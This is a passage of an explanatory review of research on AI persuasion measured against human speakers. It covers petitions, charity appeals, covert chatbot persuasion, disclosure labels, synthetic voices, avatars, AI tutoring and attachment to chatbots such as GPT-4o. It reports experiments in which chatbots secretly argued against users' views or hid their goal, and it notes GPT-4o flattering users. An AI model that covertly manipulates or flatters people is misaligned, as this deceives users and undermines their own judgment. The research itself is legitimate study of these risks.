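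Afterwards the researchers asked everyone whether they wanted to sign. Those who did had to enter their name and email address on a separate page and agree to receive updates. Only people who finished all of this counted as signing.

The conversation raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment, in September 2025, and by 19.7 points in the second, in March 2026. People in the first experiment also gave about 8p more of a bonus to the organisation. The effect was weaker on a tedious task, in which people could click a screen up to 100 times to raise money. Those who had talked with the persuasive AI made only 2.3 more clicks, and the difference was no longer significant when the petition on child poverty was excluded from the analysis.

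These effects are large for a short chat. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the effects matched or exceeded many results from earlier petition experiments, including some with face-to-face canvassers. But a canvasser has to persuade people to stop and listen, while the researchers paid these participants to chat.

#### Facts change opinions more than they produce signatures

The second experiment compared eight strategies.

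| Strategy | What the AI did | Rise in signing |
|---|---|---|
| All combined | Chose freely among the others | 23.7 pp |
| Implementation intentions | Helped the person plan when, where and how to act | 21.2 pp |
| Commitment escalation | Led the person in small steps from shared values to a pledge | 20.6 pp |
| Emotion, identity, regret and impact (four separate strategies) | Appealed to feelings, self-image, future regret or the results of one person's action | Between 16.2 and 20.6 pp |
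| Information about the issue | Gave new facts, evidence and expert findings | 16.2 pp |

The information strategy, which had changed opinions most in the earlier British study, again did well on opinions but came last on signatures. In the first experiment, too, it raised support for the petitions by 0.20 standard deviations, against 0.07 for other prompts, without producing more signatures. People's sense of having learned a lot correlated strongly with changes in opinion (0.87 and 0.85 in the two experiments) but weakly and negatively with signing (−0.15 and −0.16).

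The researchers also compared effects on opinions with effects on signing, and found correlations of only 0.05 across 15 conditions and 0.18 across eight strategies. They conclude that changing minds and producing action work differently. That is plausible, but with so few data points, the 95% confidence intervals run from about −0.5 to 0.5 and from −0.6 to 0.8, so a moderate relationship could easily exist.

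The emotional and identity strategies are the closest to a speaker's craft, resembling charismatic leadership tactics such as stories and moral conviction. For the emotional strategy, the AI had instructions to use vivid images, take the perspective of those affected, and present the issue as an injustice. For the identity strategy, it had instructions to describe the person as someone who acts on their values. Both strategies worked, but neither stood out. The overall result implies that the four strategies grouped in the table averaged about 19 points. With roughly 1,000 people per strategy, chance could produce a gap of about 4 points between two equally good strategies.

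So the experiment can't show whether a stirring appeal works better than a practical plan. But it suggests that stirring appeals are at less of a disadvantage here than in the experiments on opinions, where storytelling and appeals to moral values clearly did worse than facts.

Under all eight strategies, the AI tried to get the person to sign the petition, and no group received just a polite request. Some of the effect may therefore come from spending seven minutes with a person or an AI that keeps returning to the petition, whatever else it says.

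### Written appeals for donations

An AI that writes 300 words at a time can be more persuasive by supplying more facts. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) tested AI persuasion in much less space, using social media posts of up to 280 characters for six American cancer charities. Each participant saw six posts on one page, some written by GPT-4.5 and some by people, and could divide a 10-cent bonus between the charities and themselves.

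The first experiment had 658 participants, and its human writers were 16 people with academic training in the behavioural sciences. The average AI post received 14.2% of the bonus, compared with 12.7% for the average human post. The second had 642 participants, and its writers were 164 members of the public, who competed for ten $10 prizes for the best posts. The average AI post received 13.3%, compared with 10.5% for the average human post. Both differences are statistically significant, but each amounts to less than a third of a cent per post.

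The posts also competed for the same 10 cents, so the experiments show which appeals people preferred to reward, not whether a charity would raise more in total by using AI. The donation contest with professional canvassers is better evidence on that because each participant had only one persuader, though that money also came from the researchers.

Length can't explain the first of these small leads, because the AI's posts averaged 36 words and the trained writers' posts 39. The AI used more positive and more moral language, longer words and a wider vocabulary, and its posts were harder to read. Style may have helped it, but Caffier and colleagues only compared the texts afterwards and didn't test plain and emotional versions of the same appeal.

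Tailoring posts to the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity increased donations compared with generic posts only in the second experiment, in which people wrote for readers like themselves. In both experiments, posts tailored to a different kind of reader did worse than correctly tailored ones.

### Rallying people who already agree

Most people at a political rally already support the speaker. A good speaker may leave them more certain of their views and more willing to act on them. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* tested whether an AI could make people more certain. Participants talked with an AI that tried to strengthen their view on an issue such as housing, immigration or economic policy, tried to weaken it, or discussed something non-political.

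The AI made people less confident in their beliefs for up to 21 days. There was no evidence that it could make them more confident.

One possible reason is that people who already hold a view have heard the main arguments for it, so a supportive chatbot has little to add, while an opposing one can raise points they haven't considered. Many may also have started near the top of the scale, leaving little room to increase. The lack of a crowd may matter too, as the Lausanne cooperation game suggested.

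In the petition experiments, the AI changed opinions mainly among people who had not supported the petition beforehand, but it increased signing mainly among those who had. Hackenburg and colleagues connect this to political scientists' distinction between persuasion and mobilisation. An AI may thus be able to get sympathisers to act, which is part of a rallying speaker's job, without making them any surer that they are right. Perhaps they had mainly lacked an occasion to sign rather than conviction.

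### Eight weeks of covert argument

People also talk to chatbots without intending to discuss politics. In principle, a company or a government could make a popular chatbot favour one side whenever a political issue came up, and wait for the effect to build. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this with 3,160 people and a chatbot of their own.

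The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups. The first used a modified chatbot that secretly argued against each participant's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic arose naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot, and the third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

| What people experienced | Change in attitude | Equivalent change on a yes-or-no policy question |
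|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert argument | 0.034 standard deviations | 1 pp |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 standard deviations | 21 pp |

The 21 points are a change in the share of supporters, not in average ratings. If ratings on a 0–100 scale have a standard deviation of 30 points, the open conversation moved people by about 11 points, which is normal for a persuasive chatbot, and the covert version moved them by about 1. If the three groups were of similar size, the covert effect is hard to distinguish from zero.

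The gap is most likely due to how much argument people encountered. Someone who spends eight weeks asking for recipes and spreadsheet help may never mention the policy, but still counts in the average. Secrecy also limits what a chatbot can say. It can slip a doubtful remark into an answer about taxes, but the user will probably notice if it recites thirty facts on one side.

Timing may have added to the difference. The open conversation came at the end, so its effect presumably had little time to fade, while the effect of a remark in the second week had six weeks to fade. In the earlier British study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that less than half of a whole conversation's effect remained after a month.

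*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compared models that gave ordinary information with models explicitly told to argue for a side. The models told to argue clearly changed people's political choices. Those that gave ordinary information had no detectable effect, and the experiment was precise enough to rule out the smallest effect the researchers had considered worth finding.

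Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. That seems right for this kind of use, but the experiment is less informative about a lecturer's kind of influence. A lecturer argues openly to a class for an hour every week of a term, and the nearest equivalent would be eight open conversations rather than eight weeks of hints.

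### Getting people to listen

The political scientist John Zaller divided persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. Laboratory experiments nearly always measure only acceptance, because the researchers make sure that participants receive the message. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) studied both steps in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*.

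#### A chatbot against a teacher on video

In December 2024 the researchers tried to persuade 5,198 Americans that illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower fees that state colleges charge residents. Some participants chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was instructed to use techniques from deep canvassing. Others watched a three-minute video of a teacher who described excellent students of his who couldn't afford college because of their immigration status. The researchers chose the video because it had been very persuasive in an earlier study.

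| | Effect straight afterwards, on a 5-point scale | Effect after five weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 0.363 | 0.206 |
| Teacher on video | 0.349 | 0.196 |

The two tied both times, and each kept a little over half of its effect. This comes closer than most studies to comparing a chatbot with a lecturer, since the teacher had a face, a voice and a true story about his own life. However, the chatbot wrote a median of only 258 words and was not trying to supply as many facts as possible. In a second experiment with 5,267 people and three policies, campaign adverts of 30 to 60 seconds did at least as well as Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

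Chen and colleagues found in their 2026 experiments that newer models are more persuasive than such adverts. Nobody has repeated the comparison with the teacher for these newer models, so it is unclear whether he would match them.

#### What it costs to persuade a voter

The researchers then bought advertisements on Meta's platforms that invited people to talk with the chatbot, and worked out what each persuaded voter would cost. The sum is simple. If a conversation costs $3.68 and 5% of conversations win a lasting supporter, each supporter costs

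$3.68 ÷ 0.05 ≈ $74

| How the campaign reaches people | Cost per view or conversation | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video advert that viewers can't skip | $0.05 | 0.05 pp | $100 |
| Advert inviting people to chat | $3.68 | 5 pp | $74 |
| The same, with a $1 payment for chatting | $2.64 | 5 pp | $53 |
| Paying members of a survey website to chat | $2.39 | 5 pp | $48 |

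The chatbots look cheaper, but the assumptions in the third column heavily favour them. The teacher's video also had an effect of about 5 points after five weeks. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of a video's effect would survive outside an experiment. The median answer was 14%, but the researchers used the lowest, 1%, for the video. They assumed the chatbot would keep all of its effect, even though people who came through the adverts engaged less than paid participants.

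The median answer would put the video's effect at 0.7 points and the cost per persuaded voter at $0.05 ÷ 0.007, or about $7, far less than for any of the chatbots. The researchers chose the low figure to be conservative about advertising, and they acknowledge both assumptions. Still, the estimates don't establish that chatbots are the cheaper method.

#### Why exposure may matter more than skill

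Even with a dollar on offer, few people wanted to talk. The paid version of the advert reached 8,253 people and produced 73 conversations in which the person wrote at least two messages, which is fewer than one in a hundred. The number of people a campaign persuades is

people reached × share who talk × effect on those who talk

If 0.88% of a million people agreed to talk with a chatbot and it won over 5% of them, it would win over about 440 people. A chatbot twice as persuasive would win over about 880. If 10% agreed to talk with the original chatbot, it would win over 5,000.

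Doubling the share of people who listen would help as much as doubling how far their opinions move, but the audience has more room to grow. The best chatbots already move opinions about as far as anyone has managed in a short conversation, while more than 99% of the potential audience isn't listening. Hackenburg and colleagues likewise suspect that attracting attention, more than choosing the right technique, is the main obstacle to using AI to make people act.

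The owner of a popular chatbot doesn't need to pay for an audience. Velez and colleagues imitated this situation with users who had come for something else.

By the autumn of 2026, American campaigns were using AI text messages ahead of the midterm elections, mostly to hear from more voters and sometimes to persuade them, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that if superhuman persuasion were available to every campaign and intelligence agency, its effects should be visible by now, and finds no evidence of them. This is a good argument against a huge influence on voters, but a weaker one against a small influence. According to Vargiu and Nai, ordinary political advertising shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point, and a shift of that size can decide a close race without anyone being able to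 trace it.

### Labels, disclosures and warnings

Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required companies to make sure people know when they are talking with an AI. In the week before the rule took effect, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested whether this disclosure makes people harder to persuade. The study gave 1,500 British adults the same chatbot, which used facts and evidence to argue for one of 60 policies.

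| What people saw before and during the chat | Shift in opinion, on a scale from 0 to 100 |
|---|---|
| No notice | 12.6 points |
| A prominent "AI-generated" label | 13.1 points |
| The label, plus the chatbot's purpose and instructions | 6.3 points |

The label made no meaningful difference. Nearly everyone remembered seeing it, but 98% to 99% of people in every group, including those given no notice, knew they were talking with an AI. Similarly, in Chen and colleagues' earlier experiment, Claude did just as well when it posed as a human.

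Some research even suggests that people may be easier to persuade when they think they're hearing from an AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed questions such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. All of them talked with an AI, but some thought it was another participant. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many people think an AI holds no real opinion or can't change its position, so they see little point in arguing with it. Stanford Graduate School of Business's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* reports that people were also more open to an opposing message when they thought it came from an AI. These effects may be limited to certain topics, as they didn't appear in the larger policy experiments.

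#### Knowing what the chatbot wants

Telling people the chatbot's purpose halved its effect. Those who were told argued back more in their heads, felt about 5 points colder towards the chatbot on a 100-point scale and found the conversation more manipulative, though they weren't noticeably angrier. They didn't leave early, and they wrote slightly more messages than people who weren't told.

The notice included the chatbot's position, its method, and its instruction to conceal its goal, all at once. Any listener might become suspicious on learning that a speaker has been told to hide something. A lecturer's audience usually knows that the lecturer wants to convince them, and that knowledge alone might reduce persuasion less.

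However, a much vaguer warning worked about as well. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, told people that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, and that someone can prompt them to persuade or manipulate. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, this warning reduced changes of opinion by 48% (95% interval 37% to 60%). Also telling people which side the AI would take made no significant difference. The warning seems to have made people more careful in that conversation without putting them off AI, since their general trust in it hardly changed.

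A warning may protect people less when the evidence is one-sided. In *Just the facts*, the follow-up to the conspiracy experiments, warning believers that the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken its effect. Their belief fell by 9.1 points, about 1.8 less than in the standard version. But the interval around that difference is wide enough to include a 6-point weakening, more than half the effect, so the results on politics and on conspiracies may not conflict.

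Persuasion can still work when it is open. Half of a large effect remained after the fullest disclosure, and in the eight-week experiment only the openly persuasive conversation worked.

#### Disapproval of the campaign

Disclosure also changed what people thought of the campaign behind the chatbot. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, people who saw the chatbot's purpose and instructions found the campaign's methods less acceptable and wanted stronger penalties for the campaign. The AI label alone had no such effect.

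*The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) asked people in the United States and Britain to imagine that a campaigner or an AI chatbot had contacted them about an issue they cared about. In some versions, the campaign took the opposite side and adapted its arguments to what they said to try to change their opinion. The paper reports that people viewed outreach less favorably when it tried to persuade them, and also when it used AI. People may react differently to a real message that interests them than to an imagined one, but the result gives campaigns a reason not to disclose what their chatbots are doing.

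Showing people a chatbot's instructions could also reduce its audience. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr required all participants to complete two rounds of conversation, including those who had just read the instructions. A voter who receives the same notice on a phone can delete the message, and the experiment could not measure how many would.

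## Adding a voice and a face, 2020–2026

Most of these chatbots worked in typed text, which leaves out much of what an audience notices about a lecturer. A speaker can change the point of a sentence by stressing a different word. In "We can cure this", a speaker can stress "can" to answer someone who doubts that a cure is possible, or "we" to tell listeners that the work is theirs to do. A pause makes people wait for the next word, and varied pitch keeps a long talk from becoming monotonous. Gestures can mark a contrast or show how big something is. Eye contact makes listeners feel that the speaker is talking to them, and it helps the speaker see who is lost.

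Listeners also judge speakers by their voices. A voice can suggest age, health, mood, intentions and personality, as Bruder, Breda and Larrouy-Maestri note in *Attractive synthetic voices* (2025). A chatbot's voice can do the same, although the program has no age or health.

### What makes a voice sound charismatic

For *What Makes a Speaker Charismatic?* (2020), Yang, Huynh and colleagues at Columbia University looked for the features of a charismatic voice. They took 60 clips of 20 seconds each from talks, lectures and interviews on YouTube. Half the speakers were women, and none were celebrities. In all, 97 people rated clips for charisma and 17 other traits.

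Voices that were louder, higher, faster and more varied in pitch got higher ratings for charisma. Varied pitch was significant for both sexes, loudness only for women, and high pitch and speed only for men, but with 30 clips of each sex the researchers could easily have missed a real relationship. They also asked the raters to read a short passage aloud, first naturally and then charismatically. The raters' voices became louder, higher and more varied in pitch, so people seem to share an idea of how charisma sounds.

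The raters agreed less about who had charisma, scoring 0.30 on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The clips differed in their words as well as their voices, so the correlations don't show what would happen if a speaker changed only the pitch. Yang and colleagues also cite an earlier study of male lecturers with nearly the opposite result, in which people found slower speech and a narrower pitch range more charismatic. Perhaps listeners want more time when the material is difficult.

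Speakers who asked questions were also rated as more charismatic, which fits the list of charismatic leadership tactics, while those who talked about themselves or used negative words were rated as less charismatic. This evidence is weaker because the researchers tested 73 categories of words and only six passed the usual test of significance, when three or four would be expected to pass by chance.

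People who found a speaker charismatic usually found the speaker persuasive too. But they gave both ratings after the same 20 seconds, and the researchers didn't measure whether anyone's opinion had changed.

### A robot with a charismatic voice

Synthetic speech allows a cleaner test, because a program can say the same words in two voices. Kerstin Fischer, Oliver Niebuhr and their colleagues in Denmark did this with a robot that led creativity workshops for five classes of university students (Brewer Gillham, 2023, *Can charismatic robots help teams be more creative?*). The robot, which appeared only on video, introduced the task and assured the teams that there were no bad ideas. The students then brainstormed from pictures and invented a chocolate product, and the robot congratulated them at the end.

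Students heard a robot leader speak either in a matter-of-fact voice or with the pitch range and stress of a charismatic speaker. Those who heard the charismatic voice produced more original and elaborate ideas, and had a higher opinion of the robot and of their own teamwork. The students who heard the plain voice rated themselves as more efficient and resilient, possibly because a duller leader left them to organise themselves.

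The study covered only five classes, and the researchers acknowledge that the students' earlier experiences in those classes may have affected the results. They also expect the effect to vary between languages and cultures. Like the workers who stuffed envelopes in Birmingham, the students did better at something they had already agreed to do, and the robot was not trying to change their opinions.

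### Synthetic and human voices

Until recently, a synthetic voice was an obvious handicap. Bruder and colleagues tested how much of that handicap remained by playing 75 Americans recordings of the sentence "Kids are talking by the door". Four actors and four synthetic voices each spoke it in neutral, happy, sad and angry tones.

The Max Planck Society's *How attractive do AI voices sound?* (2025) reports that listeners found synthetic voices less attractive than human ones on average and were less keen to interact with them, though individuals differed a lot. Happy voices did better than sad or angry ones, whether human or AI. Asked afterwards which voices were human, listeners identified the human ones correctly 86% of the time and the AI ones 55% of the time. They therefore mistook AI voices for human 45% of the time, but they could still hear some difference, since they judged the real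 human voices to be human much more often.

The research was published in October 2025, but its voices were made in December 2022 with the commercial services Murf and Lovo. Voice chatbots in later persuasion experiments used newer systems from OpenAI and ElevenLabs, so the handicap may have shrunk or disappeared. A single short sentence also gives an actor or a synthetic voice little chance to impress listeners.

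#### Sounding sure

A voice can express confidence without changing a word, which a text chatbot can't do. *Does Speech Prosody Shape Social Perception Equally for AI and Human Voices?* (2025) describes an experiment in which 40 Chinese listeners heard geography facts and trivia spoken in a confident or doubtful tone. Eight people recorded the sentences, and Huawei's voice assistant, Xiaoyi, cloned their voices.

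The human voices scored higher than the clones for trustworthiness (by 0.60 standard deviations), attractiveness (0.84) and sounding human (1.36). Listeners rated speakers more favorably when a statement sounded more confident, and on several social qualities the increase was steeper for the clones. This fits the confidence heuristic, with the wording held constant. But listeners rated confidence and the other qualities from the same recording, so a pleasant recording could have scored well on everything.

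Expressiveness also made human voices more appealing, but not the clones. The paper attributes this to people treating AI as an outsider and not giving it credit for showing feeling. A simpler explanation is that the clones were poor copies. In the confident recordings, their pitch was significantly lower than that of the people they imitated, and better clones might have been given the same credit as the human voices. If the first explanation is right, better technology won't make a chatbot seem as warm as a lecturer to listeners who know it is AI.

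#### Being understood

Voice clones already meet the basic requirement of being understood. *AI Voices Are Easier to Understand than Human Voices* (AIP, 2026) reports that Patti Adank and Han Wang found clones up to 20% more intelligible than human speech in noisy conditions. The clones also did better with older listeners, with both American and British listeners, and when the speech was filtered to mimic a cochlear implant. Adank had expected the opposite, and more than 100 acoustic measurements didn't explain the result. The report doesn't name the cloning system, so it is unclear how far the result applies to others.

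A clearer voice might also make a claim more believable if people mistake ease of listening for truth, but the researchers tested only whether people understood it. Anuschka Schmitt concludes that people also overestimate what a system can do when it sounds lifelike. Her review of earlier research is the subject of LSE's *How far should we trust the voice of AI?* (2025).

Older evidence on storytelling favours humans. The paper on confident tone cites an experiment in which people heard the same advertising story from a human or a synthetic narrator. They found the human clearer and more persuasive, said they paid more attention to the human, and remembered more when the human told the story.

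### Video against text

In the familiar account of John F. Kennedy's debate with Richard Nixon, radio listeners thought Nixon had won, while television viewers preferred Kennedy. *Is bad news on TV tickers good news?* cites research by James Druckman, who found that viewers relied more on the candidates' personal traits than listeners did.

But in large experiments, the difference in persuasion between watching a message and reading it is small. Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues (2021), in *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text*, tested a selection from 72 clips on 7,609 Americans. For each message, they randomly assigned each person to watch the video, read a transcript that also described the images, or see nothing. The table gives the differences, measured in standard deviations.

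| Comparison | Political adverts | Covid-19 clips |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that the events really happened, video against text | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Agreement with the message, video against text | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Agreement with the message, text against nothing | 0.07 | 0.14 |

Video made people noticeably more confident that a politician had really said something, but it raised their agreement only slightly, by about 2 or 3 points on a typical scale from 0 to 100.

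In Wittenberg's experiments, the speaker's voice and image added only 2 or 3 points to the effect of a transcript, but that roughly doubled it. It isn't clear how much they would add for a chatbot that already moves people by 13 points. The chatbot would gain 2 or 3 points if a voice and face add a fixed amount, and far more if they multiply the effect of the words. A fixed amount seems more likely, since the words in these experiments were so weak that a small gain was enough to double their effect. The transcripts were also dull to read, so a well-written article might have narrowed the gap between text and video.

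Paid participants watched whatever the researchers gave them. David Rand, one of the researchers, suggests in MIT News' *Is watching believing?* that video may attract the attention of people scrolling through a news feed and so reach more of them.

Viewers respond to who is speaking. *More than scientists* compared short climate videos and found that the speaker's attributes accounted for over 21% of the variation in how motivated each viewer felt to act. Older, attractive men filmed in nature motivated viewers most. Measures such as message length and sentence length explained only 3%, but they barely capture how good an argument is, and viewers' motivation was self-reported.

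#### Listening well on a video call

A conversation also lets a speaker show interest in the other person. In *Listen for a change?*, professional canvassers discussed unauthorised immigration by video with 1,485 Americans for about ten minutes each. The researchers independently varied whether the canvasser told a persuasive story about an undocumented immigrant and whether the canvasser listened attentively and without judgment.

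The story reduced prejudice and changed attitudes to policy, and the effect was still there five weeks later. Good listening improved people's opinion of the canvasser and made them think more about the issue, but it did not make the story more persuasive.

Listening was no more persuasive in this study, even when a skilled human did it and people could see their face. That makes it less likely that chatbots failed at deep canvassing only because people can't feel heard by a machine. The results support storytelling more, though the researchers compared a story with no story, rather than with ten minutes of evidence.

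### Chatbots that talk

Experiments on persuasion by voice chatbots have only recently begun. In a small experiment reported in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), 24 people spoke with a language model for four turns and changed their views more than a control group. They could read the arguments in a transcript as they talked, as well as hear them. Judging from the published totals, the control group had only about nine people.

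*The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial, with 616 people in Britain. Participants rated from 0 to 10 whether feminism had "not gone far enough" or had "gone too far". Most then talked aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes and could interrupt it as they would a person. The control group recorded a short statement of their own views.

| What the model was told | Shift compared with the control group, from 0 to 10 |
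|---|---|
| To hold that feminism has not gone far enough | 0.96 towards "not far enough" |
| To hold that feminism has gone too far | 0.38 towards "too far" |
| Nothing about which side to take | 0.37 towards "not far enough" |

The largest shift equals about 10 points on a scale from 0 to 100, similar to the effect of many typed chatbots. This shift is striking because the researchers didn't tell the model to persuade anyone, only to keep its position if it could defend it. The trial shows that a talking chatbot can change opinions, but it had no typed version for comparison, so we can't tell whether speech made the chatbot more persuasive.

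The content of the arguments may explain why one side did better. A second model labelled the transcripts and found new evidence in 98% of conversations on the more successful side and 88% on the other. GPT-4o hedged more and changed the subject more often when it argued that feminism had gone too far. It accommodated or flattered users in nearly every conversation. This behaviour was associated with how much users enjoyed the conversation and how persuasive they thought it was, but not with how far their opinions moved. Because so few conversations lacked flattery, the last result is only weak evidence that flattery doesn't change opinions.

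#### A beluga whale and three women

In October 2026 Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn published *Whale You Go Green?*, which compared talking avatars with a text chatbot. They randomly assigned 576 Americans to one of four avatars, the chatbot or no conversation. The avatars were a beluga whale, the activist Greta Thunberg, the actor Emma Watson and an unnamed woman. The whale talked about its home and its pod. Participants knew that the two famous women were simulations. Before and after the conversation, participants chose between products on a mock shopping page.

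People who had talked with any of the four avatars chose more sustainable products than those who had used the text chatbot. The avatars had almost the same advantage over no conversation, so the text chatbot seems to have done hardly better than no conversation. The four avatars didn't differ significantly from one another, so there is no sign that a celebrity's face helped. Only the whale avatar significantly improved environmental attitudes compared with no conversation. About two months later, among the 287 people who returned, the whale group also chose more sustainable products than the control group, although there had been another session in between.

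This is the best evidence so far that a voice and face can help an AI persuade, but the experiment's design favoured them. All the chatbots had the same facts, but apart from one comparison between packages, each could give numbers only when asked. The typed chatbot therefore couldn't use the method that has worked best in text. Nobody bought anything, either. The avatars added speech and an image together, so the experiment can't show which mattered.

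Other comparisons have been less encouraging. Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn cite an experiment in which text, voice and avatar versions of a user's "future self" had similar effects, and another in which a visible character felt more present but didn't reliably lead people to choose healthier snacks. *An Experimental Apparatus for Embodied Conversational AI* (2026) describes software that uses the sound from a commercial voice assistant to move an avatar, so researchers can test the effect of adding a body without changing the voice or the words.

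### What happens when the AI has to talk

At about 150 words a minute, the AI's average message in the typed contests run by Hackenburg and colleagues would take two minutes to say aloud:

294 ÷ 150 ≈ 2 minutes

The debaters' 54-word messages took 95 seconds to type but would take only about 22 seconds to say, so the human would be faster in a spoken debate. The machine would be slower than it was in text.

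A spoken conversation might last 14 minutes, as the typed ones usually did. A persuader who talked for half that time at 150 words a minute would say 1,050 words. If each persuader made as many fact-checkable claims per word as when typing, about one in 52 words for the AI and one in 60 for the coached debaters, the AI would make about 20 claims and a debater about 18.

| Persuader | Words, typed | Claims, typed | Words, spoken | Claims, spoken |
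|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 1,900 | 37 | 1,050 | 20 |
| Coached debater | 280 | 4 to 5 | 1,050 | 17 |

In text, the AI makes about eight times as many claims as the debater, but in speech it would make only about a fifth more. If the number of claims is the main reason the AI wins, a well-prepared human expert should be nearly as persuasive in a spoken conversation. The typed experiments can't test this prediction.

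The spoken experiment on feminism shows how much slower talk is than typed text. GPT-4o and the user together said about 1,310 words in ten minutes, or 126 a minute. The AI in the typed contests produced 136 a minute by itself. The comparison is rough because Frantzi and colleagues also limited the length of the model's replies.

The prediction could be wrong for two reasons. People repeat themselves and lose their thread when they talk, so a debater might fit far fewer than 17 claims into seven minutes. The coached debaters had also spent 16 hours preparing for ten known topics, and on an unexpected topic they might run out of facts, while the AI would not.

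The AI might also avoid the limit. A voice chatbot can show figures and charts on a screen while it talks, as a lecturer does with slides, and the listener can read them faster than anyone could say them. Some people play recorded lectures at higher speed, and a very clear synthetic voice might remain easy to follow at 200 words a minute. Finally, people had to wait a minute and a half for each reply from the AI that tied with the debaters. A talking AI can answer at once, so it might keep whatever advantage comes from not boring people.

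Delivery could give the human the advantage if listeners continue to find human voices warmer and more trustworthy. The experiments on video and on listening suggest that delivery would add a few points at most. But the people in those adverts and video calls were not chosen for their speaking skill, and the best lecturers may gain more from their delivery.

### AI lecturers and AI tutors

Avatars can already read out a lecture. Leiker and colleagues, in *Generative AI for Learning* (2023), randomly assigned 83 adults to a short instructional video with either a human instructor or a realistic AI-generated one. Both groups improved on a test, their gains did not differ significantly, and they had similar opinions of the videos. A study this small could have missed a moderate difference, and presenting an ordinary training video doesn't take much skill. Students have sometimes learned as much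 from a hesitant human lecturer as from a fluent one, so equal test scores don't show that an avatar is as good a speaker.

Vom Kolke's thesis came closer to testing oratory, and in it the avatar did worse than a human speaker. But listeners apply some of their usual prejudices to synthetic teachers. The paper on confident tone cites a study in which students thought AI instructors with older-sounding voices were more credible.

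The best-known success of AI in teaching didn't depend on delivery. In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), Kestin and colleagues tested a typed tutor based on GPT-4 with 194 physics students at Harvard. Each student studied one topic at home with the tutor and another in class, where students worked on problems with help from instructors. Half used the tutor first, and half went to class first.

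Judging by tests before and after each lesson, the students learned about twice as much with the tutor as in the class, and typically in less time. They also felt more engaged and motivated. The class was a demanding comparison, since the experiment by Deslauriers and colleagues had already found that Harvard students learned more in classes of this kind than in polished lectures.

But this experiment tested tutoring, not oratory. The tutor led each student through problems one step at a time, responded to individual mistakes and let students work at their own pace. The instructors had also given it worked solutions so that it would explain the physics correctly. A lecturer speaking to 300 people can't stop for each person's mistake, however good the delivery.

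## Loyalty to chatbots, 2023–2026

Students may remember an inspiring lecturer for decades, and some will defend an old teacher against critics. People also grow attached to speakers they have never met. In 1956 the social scientists Donald Horton and Richard Wohl called this a parasocial relationship, a one-sided bond with a performer who doesn't know the audience member exists. They were describing radio and television hosts who chatted to the audience as if to a friend.

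A chatbot replies to each user, which a television host could not do for each viewer. It may also remember earlier conversations, and it is available at any hour. Many researchers still call the user's bond with a chatbot parasocial, because the program presumably doesn't care about the user in return, but to the user it looks more like a friendship.

People have plenty of opportunity to form these bonds. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,028 British adults, of whom 33% had turned to AI for company, conversation or emotional support during the previous year and 4% did so daily. Most had used general assistants such as ChatGPT, and only 5% had used an app designed for companionship.

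### Companions that changed overnight

Replika is an app in which each user talks with a single character, and the company reported more than 40 million users in 2025. In earlier research summarised in *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026), users described the relationship much as they would a human friendship, and people who were distressed or isolated could become attached when the chatbot gave them emotional support.

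In 2023 the company removed erotic role-play from the app. According to research reviewed in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026), many users were distraught, and some regarded the change as the death of their companion. Users also felt betrayed and blamed the company. The company later restored the feature for some users, according to a news report cited in *Me and My Bot* (2026).

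When another companion app, Soulmate, shut down, users who thought their companion belonged to the app mourned it. Others saw their companion as a personality that they could recreate on another service, and tried to do so. Students can't do this with a human teacher, so this kind of loyalty has no close parallel in a lecture hall.

### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

A much larger protest concerned GPT-4o, a general-purpose model that many people used for work. OpenAI released it in May 2024 and kept it as ChatGPT's default for 451 days. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made the model too flattering. On 7 August 2025 the company replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, and during the launch demonstration it asked GPT-4o to write its own eulogy.

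Users began protesting under the hashtag #keep4o within hours of OpenAI removing GPT-4o. One said farewell to a chatbot named "Hugh" and wished for "a chance to say goodbye". Another wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who had cried all morning. OpenAI brought the model back as an option within days.

GPT-4o's return lasted about six months. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced in *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* that it would remove the model from ChatGPT on 13 February. The company said it had restored GPT-4o because some paying users needed more time to move their projects and preferred its "conversational style and warmth", but that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune that users were protesting again, partly because they found the newer model cold. This time OpenAI went ahead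 with the removal, though developers could still use GPT-4o through its programming interface.

If ChatGPT had about 800 million users, 0.1% of them would be 800,000 people, a huge following for a lecturer. Some of those people may only have liked how the model wrote code or stories, so the number of devoted users was probably smaller.

#### What users said they valued

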